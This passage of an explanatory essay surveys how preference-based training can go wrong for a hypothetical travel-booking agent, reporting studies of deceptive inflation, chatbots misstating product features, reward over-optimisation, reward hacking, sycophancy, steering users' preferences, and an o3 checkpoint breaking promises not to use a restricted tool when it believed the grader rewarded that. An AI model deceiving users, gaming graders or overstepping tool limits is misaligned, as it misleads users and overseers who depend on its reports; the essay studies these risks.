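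They assume that the same events always look the same to the rater. They then prove that a policy that looks best to raters but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it. The proof already allows for unlimited comparisons, so collecting more would not help. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same judgements.

A designer who knows what raters see, and what they assume about the rest, can partly correct for their limited view by looking for values that would explain their judgements given those assumptions. But the judgements may still fit more than one set of values. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the assistant had switched error messages off. The designer can infer only the average value of those two outcomes from the judgements, so a reward model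 could give a very high value to succeeding with the messages off, and the assistant would keep hiding errors.

This correction led to the best policy in three of four toy cases, while standard RLHF never found it. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the judgements in that case also fitted other values. The correction also requires knowing each rater's assumptions, which would be very hard to write down for a whole travel website.

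Showing raters more of what the agent did is more practical. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few time-consuming judgements, based on everything the agent did, with many quick ones based on part of it. For Ana's suitcase, checking the airline's booking record once is more useful than collecting many ratings of the agent's summary.

### When raters judge before the outcome

Even a rater who sees the whole plan has to predict how the trip will go. The agent's description influences that prediction, so training on immediate approval rewards overly optimistic descriptions.

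*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop. A chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each of three products, and the customer has to ask it about the features. The customer has one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy a product or leave. Leaving scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays €625 when a suitable product was available for €500 scores 0.8.

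They trained small open-weight models on 10,000 comparisons between conversations. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and made the comparisons. In the standard version, it judged each conversation as soon as the customer had decided. In the hindsight version, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had 8K resolution.

When a chatbot was trained on customers' immediate judgements, their satisfaction rose throughout training while their actual benefit fell below zero. In one conversation, it assured a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. A chatbot trained on judgements made in hindsight correctly said that none did.

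Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots with 200 people. Each person received a requirement and rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met it. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
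| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer the hindsight chatbot. People's immediate ratings of the standard chatbot did not correlate significantly with how much they benefited from its advice.

The standard chatbot's disregard for the truth seems to have been mostly limited to shopping. On TrustLLM, a general test, its average score for avoiding invented facts was 0.43, compared with 0.44 before training. Hindsight training raised the score to 0.50, although it also covered only shopping.

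Using simulated outcomes removes the incentive to mislead even if the outcomes are inaccurate. They don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. An agent can still learn other mistakes from inaccurate outcomes. If a simulation assumes that travellers make every connection, a booking agent will learn to recommend tight ones. Liang and colleagues also expect their method to need changes for longer, more complicated processes, and arranging a trip with several bookings is more complicated than buying a television.

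More ratings of the same kind would only make the reward model better at predicting first impressions. Unlike the simulated shop, a booking agent can ask Ana how the trip went after she gets home. The trip may be months away, and her answer will reflect luck as well as the quality of the plan, but even a few such answers would reveal an agent that oversells its hotels.

### When training finds the reward model's mistakes

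RLHF's KL penalty is meant to stop a policy from finding plans that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. If training still goes too far, the score keeps rising while the plans get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The experiment would have needed a huge number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against the proxy and used the gold model to check how good its answers really were.

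The gold score rose at first and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, so it measures how far training has moved the model. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. The formula implies that the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example:

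| Distance *d* | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0.00 |
| 14 | 196 | −0.78 |

By the last row, the model gives worse answers than before training. Ana's agent has no gold model, so its developers would see only the proxy score unless they kept asking people.

DPO trains no separate reward model, but the 2024 paper found the same rise and fall. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores, and the formula fitted these judgements with half the error of a simple quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Models often learn that longer answers are preferred, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

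More data should help with this problem, because the mistakes concern plans that people have not compared, but how much it helps is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for its effect. New comparisons of the plans the agent currently writes probably help more than additional comparisons of old ones, as the Pong agent that never scored suggests. Developers can also keep the KL penalty high or stop training early, but they then give up some of the improvement.

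Automatic checks and language-model judges also have loopholes, and exploiting them is called reward hacking. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four kinds of environment, each with a built-in flaw, such as letting the model evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

Rosu and Wang (2026) ran into reward hacking in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other depended on a behaviour they had planted in the model under investigation. Haiku learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

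Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. The trained Haiku then matched Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, on their overall measure. Training a booking agent this way would mean comparing two itineraries for the same request, and including requests that no flight can satisfy so that the agent can earn a reward for saying that none does.

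The most recent models still cheat, though less often than many others. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Several models from other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. If bookings offered as many opportunities to cheat as the test did, an agent that makes thousands of bookings a day would cheat often even at a rate of 0.8%.

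### When people want different things

A reward model that learns from many people's comparisons has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard training does this with a voting rule called the Borda count. A plan's Borda count is the share of other plans that it beats, averaged over all users. It doesn't account for how strongly anyone prefers one plan to another.

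Suppose half of all travellers care only about price and the other half only about sleeping late. Each traveller compares every pair of these four flights and never makes a mistake:

| Flight | Value to those who care about price | Value to those who care about sleep | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00, €150 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 6:30, €245 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 7:00, €240 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.67 |
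| 10:00, €250 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these comparisons would score the 7:00 flight about 0.5 points above the 6:00 and 10:00 flights, although it is nearly as early as the cheapest flight and nearly as expensive as the latest one. It scores higher because everyone prefers it to the 6:30 flight, which is both earlier and more expensive. Without the 6:30 flight in the data, the other three would tie, so the plan that the reward model scores highest can depend on which bad plans the developers included.

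The rule can also neglect a minority with a strong need. Suppose one traveller in ten uses a wheelchair and values a step-free hotel at 100. The other nine slightly prefer a hotel with stairs for its view, which they value at 1. The step-free hotel has the higher average value, 10 compared with 0.9, but travellers choose the other hotel in 90% of comparisons. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, preference learning gives too little weight to low-income students who care a great deal about Pell Grants, a form of US financial aid.

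More comparisons from the same mixture of people would only make the estimate of the Borda count more precise. The agent has to know which comparisons came from the same person to learn a reward model for each user, as variational preference learning does. If it doesn't know this, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a range of scores for each plan instead of one number. A wide range for the 10:00 flight would indicate that people disagree about it, and the agent could then ask Ana what she thinks.

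### When the agent changes what the user wants

If Ana suggests a 40-minute connection at a large airport, an agent that praises her choice may get a better rating than one that warns her she will probably miss it. Training on approval can therefore teach sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Stored memories can also make an agent sycophantic.

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, a model scored 0.685 on a separate sycophancy test (lower is better) before training, 0.700 after training on immediate judgements, and 0.667 after training with hindsight. The changes were small and came from training the model to sell things, so they are weak evidence of how sycophantic a model could become if it learned from users' approval of everything it did.

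An agent can also earn approval by changing what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models this by replacing the single reward function of an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of reward functions, R_θ. The agent's actions can change the parameters θ, so the same person can give the same event different rewards before and after the change.

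Suppose Ana is happy with ordinary hotels and thinks luxury ones are a waste of money. After enough stays in luxury hotels, she would get used to them and find ordinary ones disappointing. The table gives the value of a stay according to each version of her:

| What the agent books | Ana as she is now | Ana after she gets used to luxury |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary hotel | 8 | 3 |
| A luxury hotel | 6 | 9 |

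Suppose an agent books hotels for a traveller who rates each stay. She will rate every stay 8 if the agent leaves her tastes alone. If it books luxury hotels, she will give a few 6s while her tastes change, and then 9s for as long as she travels. An agent that learns to maximise her total rating over many years will therefore change her tastes. It can do this without deceiving her, and she will say that she is very satisfied.

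It is hard to find a rule for which of Ana's preferences should count:

- If her present preferences count, the agent should book ordinary hotels. But it would also have to keep doing so if she came to like luxury for reasons of her own, and it could never introduce her to something she would learn to love, such as hiking.
- If her later preferences count, the agent can justify any influence on her, provided that it works.
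- If her preferences at the time of each stay count, the agent does best by making her easy to please.
- If both versions of her have to agree, the agent can't recommend either hotel, because each version prefers a different one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for such situations. They show that each may allow undesirable influence or make the agent too cautious to be useful. They also find that existing training methods can systematically reward questionable influence.

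More feedback cannot settle this, because each rating reflects Ana's preferences at the time she gives it. Developers can weaken the agent's incentive to change her preferences by training it on each booking separately, so that it gains nothing from what she will like next year. It may still influence her by accident. The agent can also keep dated records of her preferences and tell her when they change. For example, it might say, "You used to choose cheaper hotels. Should I go back to those?" Her answer will still reflect her current preferences, but she will know that they have changed.

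### When the model learns to please its grader

Suppose a program scores a booking agent during training and gives full marks for every confirmed booking. An agent that follows the user's wishes and one that follows the scoring behave identically as long as the program rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second agent's behaviour reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader, the process that scores its answers, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

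Reward seeking differs from reward hacking. A coding model that always skips difficult tests is reward hacking, even if it has only learned a narrow habit and has no internal representation of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well if it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour.

To tell reward-seeking from following the user or the developer, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about its grader:

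1. They write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another party prefers the opposite. The other party might be the users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. They write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

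The grader gap is the rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it, minus the rate when the other party prefers it. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences more than the other party's. The documents have to give the two parties opposing preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may conclude that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues do not put the preferences in the prompt because models often recognise such prompts as tests.

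They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during one training run. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, but it cannot finish its task without the tool. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
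|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model was more honest than the early version if it believed that honesty earned a reward, and much less honest if it believed the opposite. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

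To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and to a copy that another team had trained to reward hack. The average gap was 33 points for the original and 86 for the copy. The o3 training run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training, so its results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Both sets of fictional documents made the early version break fewer promises, probably a side effect of drawing attention to honesty.

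When a model learns the wrong lesson, developers often add training examples in which that lesson leads to the wrong answer. This may not work if the model has learned to predict the grader. If it also predicts the grader correctly on the new examples, it will get full marks and training won't correct it.

### Why training can spread a habit nobody rewarded

The program in the booking example never rewards an agent for thinking about its grader, yet training can still make this more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is after one round of training is

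Cov(w, z) / E[w]

where *z* is 1 if an attempt at a task has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the factor by which training raises or lowers that attempt's probability before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Any trait that tends to occur in successful attempts becomes more common, whether or not it caused the success. In language models trained with GRPO, estimates from the equation closely matched how traits actually changed.

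For example, suppose an agent thinks about its grader in 10% of attempts, and each round of training makes those attempts 1.2 times as likely relative to the others. Their share rises to 11.8% after one round and, if nothing else changes, to 81% after twenty. A trick that works on only one of ten travel websites, and also starts at 10% there, would reach only 14% on that website if two of the twenty rounds used it.

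This suggests that training an agent on more kinds of task, the usual way to make it more reliable, could also make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* reaches that conclusion with a simple mathematical model in which sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They argue that developers need to identify these pressures to address the root cause of misaligned traits.

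However, reward-seeking is not inevitable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could equally produce several related motivations, which carry different risks. The bad behaviour can also be narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model cheated on many graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It helped only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

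Some evidence also suggests that models behave no worse when they are less likely to suspect a test. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising and suggests that the result may depend on what a model thinks a test is for.

One possible remedy is to make reward-seeking harmless, on the assumption that flawed training will produce some of it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving models a benign form of reward-seeking in advance, so that any reward hacking during training strengthens that form instead of a more dangerous one. The proposal is still tentative. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking throughout training and after release.

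The promise test is the most relevant result for Ana. Her agent may have promised to ask before it pays, and it may keep that promise in every test because it believes graders reward asking. If it came to believe they reward completed bookings, it might pay without asking. Neither more ratings nor a good test score would rule this out, which is another reason to have a program block each payment until she approves it.
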